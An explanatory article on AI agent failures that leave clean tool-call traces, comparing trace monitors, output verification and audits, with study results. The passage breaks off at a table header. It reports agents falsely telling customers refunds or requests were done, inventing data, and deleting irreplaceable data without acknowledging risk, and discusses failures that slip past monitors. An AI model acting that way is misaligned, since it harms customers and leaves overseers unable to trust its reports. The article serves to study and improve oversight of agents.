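# AI agent failures that leave a clean trace: what process monitoring misses and what other checks catch

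## What a tool-call trace shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating other software. The model reads a request, chooses a step and uses an outside program, called a *tool*, to perform an action such as looking up an order, updating a database or running a shell command. Each request to a tool is a *tool call*. The model reads the tool's response and chooses the next step, repeating this until it ends the task or hands it to a person. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives replying to a colleague's email and completing a financial transaction for the user as examples of what such a system can do.

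The *trace* of a run, which many researchers call a "trajectory", is the record of its messages, tool calls, arguments, tool responses and timing. Engineers read traces, or scan them with software, to notice when an agent goes wrong. Crashes and rejected calls are easy to spot, but an agent can also call the right tools in a sensible order, get a success response from every one, and still leave a wrong refund or a wrong record behind. A *clean failure* is a run that fails its task even though its trace shows no anomaly. How much engineers can rely on traces depends on how many failures are clean and what other checks would catch them.

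### What goes into a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that running programs emit about themselves. Its draft *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an entry, called a *span*, for each call to a model and each execution of a tool. A tool span carries the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, if the call ended in an error, the type of error. A model span records the model's name, the reason it stopped writing, and the number of input and output tokens (word fragments).

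A tool call's arguments and result are optional fields. Like the messages, they are not recorded until a developer turns them on, because such content is bulky, often holds personal data, and may fall under privacy rules. Products have similar defaults. The workflow scheduler described in Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* records only token counts, model identifier, latency, tool names and finish reason by default, and Elastic's agent builder leaves out prompts and responses unless an administrator opts in. "Trace" can therefore mean a full transcript or little more than a list of names and durations. Benchmark researchers usually work from the transcript, while an operations team that never changed the defaults has only the list.

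Ordinary monitoring needs little more than the basic structure of a trace. A practitioners' account published by CNCF, the foundation behind many open-source cloud projects, recommends watching signals in production that include the cost of a session against its rolling average, identical consecutive tool calls, the model's error rate, slow approvals and the health of connected systems. Software flags sessions with loops, high cost or tool errors, and people review the flagged ones. The same account warns that agents produce plausible output that is subtly wrong, and says monitoring should answer the question "Did the agent actually do what it said it did?" The listed signals aren't enough to answer that question. Under this arrangement, a run that costs the usual amount, repeats nothing and raises no error isn't flagged, so no one reviews it.

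### A refund for the wrong item

In this invented example, an online shop lets an agent handle returns. A customer bought a $40 desk lamp and an $85 keyboard in one order, and the lamp arrived broken. The agent's full trace has six lines.

| Line | Time | Event | Arguments or text | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Customer message | Asks for a refund on the broken desk lamp in order 58213 | |
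| 2 | 10:02:14 | `get_order` | order 58213 | Success: item 1, desk lamp, $40; item 2, keyboard, $85 |
| 3 | 10:02:17 | `search_policy` | "damaged item" | Success: full refund within 30 days of delivery |
| 4 | 10:02:21 | `issue_refund` | order 58213, item 2, reason "damaged" | Success: refund R-901 created |
| 5 | 10:02:24 | `close_ticket` | status "solved" | Success |
| 6 | 10:02:27 | Agent message | Tells the customer that the refund for the lamp is on its way | |

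The only mistake is one digit in line 4. Item 2 exists, belongs to this order and qualifies for a refund, so the payment tool had no reason to reject the call. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), a classification of agent failures, lists this type as "wrong argument / wrong target", meaning the agent calls the correct tool with an incorrect identifier, path or parameter. Under default settings, the log would omit the digit and show only four tool names, four durations and no error, just as it would if the agent had refunded the lamp.

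Four kinds of check could be applied to this run. One is *watching the trace*, either during the run or seconds afterwards. A monitor for errors, loops, latency and cost would not flag anything. A person or a second language model reading the content could notice that line 2 gives the lamp as item 1 while line 4 refunds item 2. If they review the refund call before it reaches the payment tool, the shop can stop the refund before any money moves.

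*Output verification* compares the delivered result, or the final state of the system, with what the task required. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built such checks for 507 simulated business tasks. In one scenario, a customer wants a refund on part of an order, and the checks test whether the order ended in the correct state, whether the refund is right, and whether the agent left unrelated customers and items alone. If run on the invented order at 10:02:30, they would show that the keyboard had been refunded but the lamp had not. The checks need a statement of what the task required, which benchmark designers write in advance but the shop would have to derive from the customer's message.

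A *spot check* is human review of a sample of runs. If the shop's staff read a random 2 percent of runs, they have a 1 in 50 chance of reading this one, and they might not read it until the next day. They are less likely to read it if they choose the sample by a risk score based on cost, errors and loops, because nothing in this run raises that score.

An *outcome audit* looks later at real-world results such as complaints, reversals, defects and losses. This customer asked for $40 and received $85, so they may well not complain. The shop might discover the discrepancy weeks later, when it reconciles refunds with damage reports, or not at all. If the lamp had been the more expensive item, the customer would have been underpaid and would probably have emailed within days.

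### Three senses of "no anomaly"

People use "no anomaly" in at least three ways, and whether the wrong refund counts as a clean failure depends on which one they mean.

- *Error-free*: no tool returned an error, and nothing crashed or timed out.
- *Normal in shape*: the length, order, repetition and cost of the steps look like those of successful runs.
- *Plausible in content*: a reader of the whole trace finds nothing wrong in it.

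Small changes to the example show how these differ. In two of the variants below, the agent refunds the lamp as the customer asked, but relies on a policy page that the shop replaced last month. The search tool still returns the old page. Under the new policy, customers with damaged goods get a replacement instead of a refund.

| What happens in the run | Error-free | Normal in shape | Plausible in content |
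|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds the keyboard | yes | yes | no |
| Agent looks up the order nine times, then refunds the keyboard | yes | no | no |
| Payment tool rejects a malformed call; agent retries and refunds the keyboard | no | yes, if successful runs often contain a retry | no |
| Agent refunds the lamp under the old policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Policy search times out once; agent retries, then refunds the lamp under the old policy | no | yes, if successful runs often contain a retry | yes |

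The last row shows that the senses are not nested, with plausible content as the strictest. A trace can contain a timeout that the agent handled properly, and a reader who checks every line will rightly find no fault with the trace.

How plausible a trace looks also depends on what the reader knows. Li and colleagues print the trace of a run in which an insurance customer, seven days late with a $210 payment, asks for an extension. The agent verifies her identity and looks up her history, which shows two payment arrangements in the past twelve months. It notes that number in a support ticket, grants a third arrangement, closes the ticket and confirms the new due date. Every tool that changed a record did so without an error. But customers in her tier were allowed at most two arrangements, so the agent should have refused. Only a reader who knows that limit can spot the breach, because the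 agent otherwise appears to have worked carefully and documented what it did.

### Evidence inside the trace and outside it

When the agent refunds the keyboard, the trace shows the contradiction between the request for a lamp in line 1 and the item number in line 4. A careful reader can catch this error from the trace alone, as long as the arguments were recorded. When the agent refunds the lamp under the old policy, the trace is internally consistent. The only evidence of the mistake is the current policy page, which the agent never opened, so a reader can't catch the error without fetching that page. Similarly, the trace won't reveal that an address was already wrong in the customer database, or that the bank later rejected a transfer the payment tool had reported as successful.

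Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call conventional trajectories "structurally complete but semantically lossy" because they record which tools the agent called and with which parameters, but not whether its messages matched the data or its actions followed the rules. They propose four consistency checks: whether the data the agent reports match what the tools returned, whether its statements about policy match the policy text, whether its actions obey that text, and whether its claims about its own actions match the calls it made. The keyboard refund fails the last check because the agent told the customer it had refunded the lamp. The refund under the old policy passes all four if the checker uses the same outdated page as the agent.

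In some cases, whether a trace shows the failure depends on what the trace includes. In another run from Li and colleagues, a customer asks for an update on a support ticket about a parcel that the carrier marked as delivered but that never came. The agent finds the ticket and reports that it is open, and the customer says thanks. The shop's rules require the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, but the agent never does. The log contains the evidence of this failure only if it includes the rules along with the conversation and tool calls.

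### The test oracle

Software testers met this problem long before agents existed. Running a program on a test input is easy to automate, but it is harder to know whether the output is right. A *test oracle* is whatever tells right output from wrong, and the term goes back to William Howden in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. People write many such programs because they don't yet know the answer. Much the same is true of an agent asked to research a market and write a report.

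*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey, sorts oracles by the source of the information they use. An *implicit* oracle relies on what is true of nearly all programs, such as that a crash is almost always a fault. It requires no knowledge of the program's purpose, so it is easy to apply but limited in what it can detect. A *specified* oracle checks behaviour against a specification. A *derived* oracle takes its standard from some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program. Where none of these is adequate, a human has to judge, and may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

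Error codes, crashes and timeouts are an implicit oracle for agents. Alarms for loops and unusual cost also belong in this category, though Barr and colleagues caution that behaviour abnormal in one system can be normal in another. Li and colleagues' checks are a specified oracle. Each check $c_i$ returns 1 or 0, and the verdict on a run is the product of these values, so one wrong or extra change to the records fails the whole run. Spot checks use the human oracle. An outcome audit fits these categories less well because its evidence does not exist until the result has been in use for a while.

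In the survey's formal definitions, an oracle $D$ maps a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false, and may have no verdict on some sequences. The ground truth $G$ is an imaginary oracle that is always right. $D$ is *sound* if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, meaning that it accepts everything correct. If $D$ is a monitor that accepts every run that raises no alarm, a clean failure is a run $a$ for which $D(a)$ is true and $G(a)$ is false, which makes it a counterexample to the monitor's soundness. A stricter monitor, such as one with a lower cost limit, removes some counterexamples but also rejects correct runs. No cost limit can reject the keyboard refund without also rejecting its correct counterpart, because the two runs cost the same.

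### Which failures matter

A failure is *consequential* if it changes something outside the conversation or if someone relies on the result. The kind of mistake is a separate question. Mazaheri and Mazaheri give every failed run two independent labels, one for the source of the error and one for its impact: an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, unnecessary cost, or none. For example, if an agent gets an item number wrong in a lookup and corrects it in the next step, the mistake costs a fraction of a cent. The same mistake moves money if it happens in a refund, and discloses personal data if it happens in a lookup whose result goes to the wrong customer.

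Two other terms partly overlap with clean failure. The first, *false success*, is a failed run in which the agent says or records that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Such failures spread unnoticed because the customer believes the matter is closed. The keyboard refund is both a false success and a clean failure, but a run can be one without the other. In one of the runs from Li and colleagues, the tool for granting an employee access to a program returned an explicit error, but the agent told the employee that the access was in place, so this false success has an error in its trace. An agent that misreads the policy and openly declines a refund the customer was due can leave an error-free trace without claiming to have done anything it did not do.

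A *corrupt success* is a run that reaches the required end state but breaks a rule or does harm on the way. For example, the agent might refund the right lamp but skip the identity check. Output verification that looks only at the order record passes such a run, but someone reading the trace could catch the problem. Advani points out that no run can be both a false success and a corrupt success, because the benchmark scores a false success as failed and a corrupt success as passed. Published figures for the share of failures that leave a clean trace range from a few percent to over 80 percent, largely because the studies count different things.

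## The case for watching the trace

Every agent run produces a trace, including the many runs for which nobody has specified the correct result. Software can read all of these traces at little cost, even while the agent is still working. A trace can also show where a run went wrong, and it sometimes reveals harm that occurred even though the end state was correct. Someone who checks only results discovers such harm late or never.

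### Time to intervene

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 traces of agents repairing software, operating a Linux terminal and analysing biological data. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, defined as the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from any route to a solution. The failed terminal runs in their benchmark had a median length of 24 steps, and the first mistake came at a median of step 7. In terminal work, 58.1 percent of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 5.3 percent of those that followed a correct one. Rahman and colleagues conclude that mistakes lead to further mistakes, though part of the gap may arise because hard tasks produce more wrong steps throughout. Either way, a monitor that recognised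 the first mistake could prevent any changes the later steps would have made.

Even the best of six leading models found that exact step in fewer than a third of the long runs. But reading traces can help without such precision. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge steps, then had it read the traces of several attempts at the same task and choose one. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, from 81.8 percent for a single attempt to 90.2 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, the rate rose only from 75.6 to 78.0 percent.

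Having a model read a trace is also far cheaper than having a person read it. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each failed run, while a diagnosis by GPT-5 alone cost about 5 cents.

An alarm prevents damage only if someone acts on it. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but on-call staff let the run continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stored traces also let investigators look for incidents afterwards. OpenAI found agent incidents in 2026 by searching months of logs. It was still working out the full extent two months after disclosing the breach, according to Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz's *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026).

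### Correct results reached the wrong way

If a user asks an agent to delete a billing profile, the agent should ask for confirmation first. The database looks the same afterwards whether or not it asked, so a check of the end state can't distinguish the two runs. Mazaheri and Mazaheri use this example to argue that final success is not a sufficient measure of an agent. They make a similar point about SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a patch fixes the reported issue but not whether the agent asked for clarification when the issue was ambiguous.

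Cao and colleagues measured how often agents reach the right end state improperly. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers under a written policy. GPT-5 acted as an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads a run and assesses it. It received the full transcript, the policy and the benchmark's reference information for the task. A run kept its success only if it passed six checks:

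$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

$U$ is the benchmark's own result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The next four factors are the consistency checks on policy, data and the agent's claims about its own actions. The last two check whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and dealt with every direct question. If $U$ is 1 but any other factor is 0, the run is a corrupt success.

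| Agent model | Domain | Success on the benchmark | Success after the six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

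The checks change which model looks better. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi on the benchmark's own score but loses to it once corrupt successes are excluded.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge called corrupt and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them, so false alarms do not explain the high rates. They did not read the successes that the judge passed, so the true rates could be higher.

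The checks behind the range of 27 to 78 percent cover what the agent told the customer as well as what it did. In the airline domain, actions that broke the policy made up only 24 to 35 percent of the violations, depending on the model. Most of the others were false statements about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions. Mistral, for example, invented flight details and got refund sums wrong. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action the customer had agreed to, then never made the tool call. A customer who relies on a false statement can lose money, but the formula counts a slip in wording the same as a forbidden cancellation, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. All three models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

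These reservations affect the size of the figures more than the basic point, since the database doesn't record what the agent told the customer.

### Damage in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the machine ran out of disk space while an agent was building a software project. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the job. The benchmark scored the run as solved.

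To look for more cases like this, they audited the whole collection for unsafe actions, including the runs that had passed. A keyword scan picked out candidates, and an LLM judge read the full trace to decide whether each action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions. It rated none of them as necessary for the task and 75 percent as irreversible, and it found that the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97 percent of cases. The most common types were overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13).

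Searching the traces for telltale text patterns was a poor substitute for reading them and would have missed 77 percent of the 65 actions. This is partly because a deletion command looks much the same whether the directory holds scratch files or someone's only copy of their data, and only the earlier steps show the difference. Even human annotators marked 54 percent of the unsafe actions as correct, because they were labeling whether each step led away from solving the task, and an agent can destroy a database without reducing its chances of passing.

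Such damage was rare in runs that passed. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which of two judges read them. The paper's counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between 0.3 and 1.2 percent. Even at the lower rate, a company that runs thousands of agents a day would have several such losses daily if its agents behaved like those in the collection.

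### Rules, loops and unusual paths

The simplest trace monitor is a list of fixed rules. After each step, or just before a tool call, a program checks the latest entry against conditions an engineer wrote in advance, such as a spending limit, a list of forbidden commands or a ban on refunds above $500. If the entry breaks a rule, the program raises an alarm or blocks the call. These rules run quickly and are easy to understand, but they cover only what the engineer anticipated, as the pattern scan in the safety audit shows.

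Other detectors check the sequence of steps. A loop detector counts how often the agent repeats a call, so it would flag an agent that looks up the same order nine times. A path detector compares the sequence of tool calls with an expected or usual one, so it would flag an agent that issued a refund without searching the policy.

A trained classifier can combine many such signals without a fixed limit for each. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built two collections of traces to test this idea in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. The first came from an assistant that answers stock-market questions using three agents and nine tools. They ran 525 user requests through it with every combination of three language models and three styles of standing instructions, from vague to strict, which makes 4,725 traces. (The paper gives the total as 4,275, but its counts of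 normal and anomalous traces also add up to 4,725.) The second has 894 traces from a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools.

Annotators wrote down the path that each request should take through the agents and tools. A script then labelled a trace anomalous if any of three conditions held:

- *Drift*: the agents left the expected path.
- *Cycle*: the system used any agent or tool more than once.
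- *Error*: the trace recorded an error status.

By these rules, 62 percent of the stock-market traces and 64 percent of the writing traces were anomalous. Pathak and colleagues reduced each trace to 16 features, including token counts, durations, and the number of steps and distinct tools. They trained detectors on 70 percent of the traces, tuned them on 15 percent and tested them on the rest. In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged traces that were anomalous, and *recall* is the share of anomalous traces that the detector flagged.

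| Detector | Labels it needs | Stock market: precision / recall | Writing: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | Normal and anomalous | 99.8% / 97.0% | 93.4% / 98.8% |
| SVDD, which draws a tight boundary around normal traces | Normal only | 97.9% / 96.4% | 87.5% / 97.7% |
| K-means, which groups similar traces | None | 83.3% / 95.4% | 90.9% / 81.4% |

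SVDD performs nearly as well as XGBoost without needing any examples of failure. This is useful because companies can collect normal runs much more easily than labelled failures.

These scores mostly concern runs with an unusual shape, so they support trace monitoring less strongly than they appear to. The labels largely describe shape. For example, a system that uses a tool twice has a cycle by definition. The features include the number of tools and the number of distinct steps, and these counts were among those that influenced the detectors most. To a considerable extent, then, the classifiers learned to reproduce the labelling script. About 43 percent of the anomalous stock-market traces also contained a recorded error.

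The labels do not show whether the user got a correct answer either. An agent that compares two companies by calling the same price tool twice would count as anomalous even if its answer were correct. Pathak and colleagues list missing details in an answer as a silent failure, but the labelling script did not cover this failure.

The script would also label the keyboard refund normal, because that agent used each tool once, in a sensible order and without an error. A detector that also labeled it normal would be scored as correct.

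XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock-market traces in the test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three others. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed traces tended to be short runs that drifted from the expected path without a loop or an error, so their features stayed within the normal range. The experiment therefore supports using these detectors to find loops, errors and detours, which waste money and sometimes signal a wrong result, but it gives little reason to expect them to find failures whose traces look normal.

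### Learning from successful runs

A monitor that uses the content of each step has a better chance of catching such failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, a method that learns the patterns within successful runs. It needs no labelled mistakes, and about 80 successful runs were enough to train it.

OAT first turns each step $t$ into a list of numbers, $h_t$, taken from the internal activity of a language model as it processes the text of that step. It then draws a smooth curve $X$ through these points and trains a small neural network $f$ to describe how a successful run moves along it:

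$$z(u) = z(0) + \int_0^u f(v, z(v))\,dX(v)$$

Here $u$ runs from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, and $z$ is a running summary of its progress. From $z$ the method computes $\hat{h}$, its reconstruction of what each step should look like if the run follows the pattern of success. The anomaly score of a step is the squared distance between the actual and the reconstructed point:

$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}(u_t) \rVert^2$$

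Yeh and colleagues scored the steps of successful runs that they had kept out of training, and set the threshold so that 20 percent of those steps exceeded it. In a failed run, OAT flags every step that scores above the threshold.

OAT was tested on 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, after the steps that contributed to each failure had been marked by hand. It reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.435. GPT-5 scored 0.181 when asked to find the same steps, below the 0.255 for picking one step at random. But an older anomaly detector that looks at each step in isolation scored 0.411, so most of OAT's advantage over GPT-5 does not depend on modelling the flow of the run. OAT's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random faulty step above a random sound one, was 0.629, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

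The method did better at ranking steps in a different collection of multi-agent runs, with an AUROC of 0.758, although it was trained only on MCP-Atlas. It scored an MCP-Atlas run in 7 milliseconds, or about one second if the operator first had to extract the internal activity, while GPT-5 took about 40 seconds.

None of this shows that OAT can tell a failed run from a successful one, because every run in the test had already failed. If each sound step has a 20 percent chance of exceeding the chosen threshold, independently of the others, a successful run of ten steps has an 89 percent chance of at least one false alarm. OAT also rescales each run by its total number of steps, which nobody knows until the run is over. As published, it can therefore help an engineer find the fault afterwards, but it would need changes before it could stop an agent midway.

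### Checking each step against constraints

AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, takes a more explicit approach and tests a trace against statements of what ought to be true. A language model generates *global constraints*, which apply to the whole run, from the list of available tools, their input and output formats, and the policy if there is one. At each step it adds *dynamic constraints* based on the task and what has happened so far.

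Each constraint has a guard and an assertion. The guard $G_C(T_{\leq k}, s_k)$ determines from the trace so far, $T_{\leq k}$, whether the constraint applies to step $s_k$. If it does, the assertion returns a verdict of satisfied or violated, with the evidence. Ordinary code can check assertions about formats, counts or equal values, while a language model checks those that depend on meaning. In one run from an online shop, the agent told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and found a different number.

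The same procedure could catch the refund for the keyboard. After the order lookup, a dynamic constraint might require any refund to carry the lamp's item number, 1. Its guard would activate when the agent called `issue_refund`, and simple code would find that the refund carried item number 2 instead.

AgentRx logs the violations. An LLM judge then reads the log and the trace and picks the first failure the agent did not recover from. The judge also assigns that failure one of nine causes, which Barke and colleagues derived by reading failed runs. The agent may depart from its instructions or plan, invent or omit information, make an invalid tool call, misread a tool's output, or plan for the wrong goal. The user may leave out something essential or ask for an action that no tool supports. A safety guardrail may block the run, or a system may be unreachable. Invalid calls, guardrails and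 unreachable systems usually leave an explicit sign, but the other six need not produce any error.

The AgentRx benchmark contains 170 failed runs, including retail tasks from τ-bench, incident reports from a cloud service and open-ended work on the web. On τ-bench, the violation log raised the share of runs in which GPT-5 found the exact critical step from 29.9 to 42.7 percent. On the web and file tasks of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the share rose less, from 32.6 to 36.4 percent. These figures use the best configuration for each set of tasks, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might see less improvement. The log can also mislead the judge. In one cloud-service run, an unreachable endpoint caused the failure, but most of the checks concerned how the agent had written its query.

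A cheaper version generates all constraints at once from the finished trace and costs 18 cents per run. The step-by-step version costs more, but it uses only what is known at each point, so an operator could in principle run it alongside a working agent and block calls that violate a constraint. This benchmark cannot show how often it would block a correct call. AgentRx, like OAT, starts from runs already known to have failed, while a production monitor must also read successful runs.

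AgentRx would catch the lamp refund under the old policy only if the shop gave it the current one.

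## The case for checking the result

A customer who writes to a company's support agent usually wants something changed, such as a booking or a bill. People who favour output verification therefore judge the agent by whether every record is right at the end, regardless of how tidy the trace is. They see messages and tool calls as useful for explaining how the agent reached that result.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks a travel company's agent for a quiet room. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. Opening the booking would reveal the failure, which a grader who read only the agent's last message might miss.

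The same article argues against grading an agent by the steps it takes. An engineer might require four calls in a fixed order: get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking, update the support ticket. An agent that opened the ticket first, skipped the needless profile lookup or repeated a lookup after a brief outage would break that rule but still do the job properly. The labels that Pathak and colleagues used to train their detectors have the same weakness. Microsoft still checks for particular calls when a task requires or forbids them, but it usually judges success by the state of the records.

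### The end-to-end argument

Network designers took the same position in 1984. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk, the network carries it in packets, and B reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. A disk fault, software mistake, memory error, lost packet or crash could damage the copy.

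The designer can check the copy once, at the end, instead of trying to make every step reliable. B reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if the contents change. A compares it with the original's checksum, and the program marks the transfer complete only if the two match. Otherwise it starts again. A perfect network would remove only one of the threats, so the program would still need the final check. With that check in place, the correctness of the copy no longer depends on the network's reliability.

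Saltzer and colleagues describe what happened at MIT when programmers relied on checks of each step instead of checking the result. Gateway computers connected several local networks, and the system checked each packet as it traveled from one gateway to the next, but not while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes it copied, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them by hand with old listings.

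Confirmations have the same limit. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent the sender a confirmation whenever it delivered a message. These confirmations were of little use to programs because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. An agent's tools send similar confirmations. When the payment tool returned "success" for the keyboard refund, it confirmed that it had carried out the call, but not that the customer had received the right refund.

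Saltzer and colleagues still saw a use for checks along the way. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of $n$ packets arrives whole with probability $0.99^n$, which is 37 percent for 100 packets and under 1 percent for 500. A program that checked only at the end would keep starting over, so some checking of individual packets saves a lot of time. Trace monitoring can save time in the same way by stopping an agent's run soon after its first mistake.

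The comparison with agents is weaker in two respects. The file-transfer program can check its copy against the original file, whereas a company often has no statement of the correct result. Issuing a refund twice also costs money, whereas copying a file twice is harmless. Saltzer and colleagues warn that if a confirmation gets lost and the program repeats its request, the network handles the two requests as different messages, and only the application can recognise the second as a duplicate. An agent that retries a refund after a timeout can thus pay the customer twice and get a success response for the second payment.

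### Comparing the final records with a goal

Benchmark designers can supply the missing standard themselves. For τ-bench, the set of simulated retail and airline conversations, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, wrote down the correct final database for each task. The score of a run is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can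 look up whatever it likes along the way.

This method works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for faults. When they read 40 failed GPT-4o runs, they still traced four to a typo or an ambiguity in the instructions. They also acknowledge that a corrupt success can pass, for example when an agent makes the right return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

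Microsoft released ThinkingBox, the software that runs and grades the 507 business tasks of Li and colleagues, in August 2026 and revised the accompanying paper later that year. A run of the quiet-room task has six steps.

1. ThinkingBox loads the task: the starting records, the customer's goal, the tools, the policy and a set of checks that the agent can't see. Here the booking starts with no special requests, and a support ticket is open.
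2. It starts a fresh copy of the tools and fills it with the starting records. Each attempt gets its own copy, so one run can't affect the next.
3. The agent talks to a second language model that plays the guest. This model supplies the booking reference and the details of the preference only when the agent asks for them.
4. After the conversation, ThinkingBox collects the changes to the records through a function hidden from the agent.
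5. It runs the checks.
6. It shuts down the copy of the tools, even if the run failed.

Li and colleagues express the grading in two formulas. Let $s_0$ be the state at the start, $s_T$ the state at the end and $\rho$ the trace. A function $\Delta_x$, written for task $x$, extracts the side effects $e$, meaning the lasting changes to the records. The verdict $V$ is the product of the task's $m$ checks:

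$$e = \Delta_x(s_0, s_T, \rho), \qquad V(x,\rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho)$$

The quiet-room task has two checks, and the run fails if either is 0. The first, $c_1$, compares a fingerprint of the final database with that of the goal state, in which the booking shows the preference and the ticket is marked as solved with the correct resolution. It is 0 if the agent updates the booking but forgets the ticket, or if it makes an extra change, such as creating a duplicate ticket. The second, $c_2$, uses an LLM judge to determine whether the agent told the guest that the preference depends on availability. It is 0 if the agent guarantees the room, even if the booking and ticket are both correct.

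Li and colleagues multiply the checks rather than average them, because an average would give partial credit for a half-finished job. They also reviewed every task by hand, removed those whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, and made sure that an agent that did nothing would fail.

The results give companies a reason to check each run instead of relying on tests before release. Microsoft had GPT-5.4 attempt every task 20 times. The model passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks, none on 45, and some on the other 334, about two thirds of the total. For those 334 tasks, one successful test is weak evidence that the agent will get the task right for the next customer.

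### Checking live work without a goal state

If a company hasn't written down the goal state in advance, it has to take its standard from another source, and the failures it can catch depend on that source.

The simplest method is to have a separate program compare the record with what the agent said it did. When the agent says it has added the quiet-room request, the program opens the booking and checks that the request is there. This would catch the empty field and the keyboard refund. It would not catch an agent that misunderstood the customer and then accurately reported what it did.

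Reconciliation compares records in two systems that should agree. The shop could match refunds in the payment system against items that the warehouse has recorded as damaged. This works best when different people or programs produce the two records. If the agent enters the same wrong item in both, the records will match and the check will miss the error.

An *invariant* is a condition that should hold after every run, whatever the customer asked for. For example, the refunds on an order should never exceed the amount paid. Engineers already check invariants in distributed systems, where many computers share the work. One invariant covers thousands of runs, but it is usually too general to show that a particular run was right. An $85 refund for an $85 keyboard is within any sensible limit, even if it was issued by mistake.

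A company can also work out the answer a second way. Software tests do this for code by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. For the damaged lamp, a short program could look up the price of the product named in the complaint and compare that $40 with the $85 the agent paid out.

When a requirement can't be checked against a database value, an LLM judge may still be able to check it by answering a narrow question. Microsoft suggests "Does the response state that the room preference is not guaranteed?" A judge can answer that from a single message, without assessing the whole run. The shop could likewise ask a judge whether the refunded product is the one the customer described as broken.

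If these methods rely on the same outdated page as the trace checks, they also miss the lamp refund under the old policy. An independent source therefore matters more than another check.

A check can also look at too little of the system. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff access and support requests. The environment contains 55 automated workflows that change records in response to other changes. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee, and each call returns success. But the employee now has more than three items, so one workflow lowers their security clearance. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away equipment they already had. A program that read back only the agent's own assignments could miss both changes.

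Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 long tasks with rules to obey. They compared agents that saw only the tools' responses with agents that also saw a log of every resulting change to the database.

| Model | Goal reached: responses only | Goal reached with no rule broken: responses only | Goal reached: with change log | Goal reached with no rule broken: with change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
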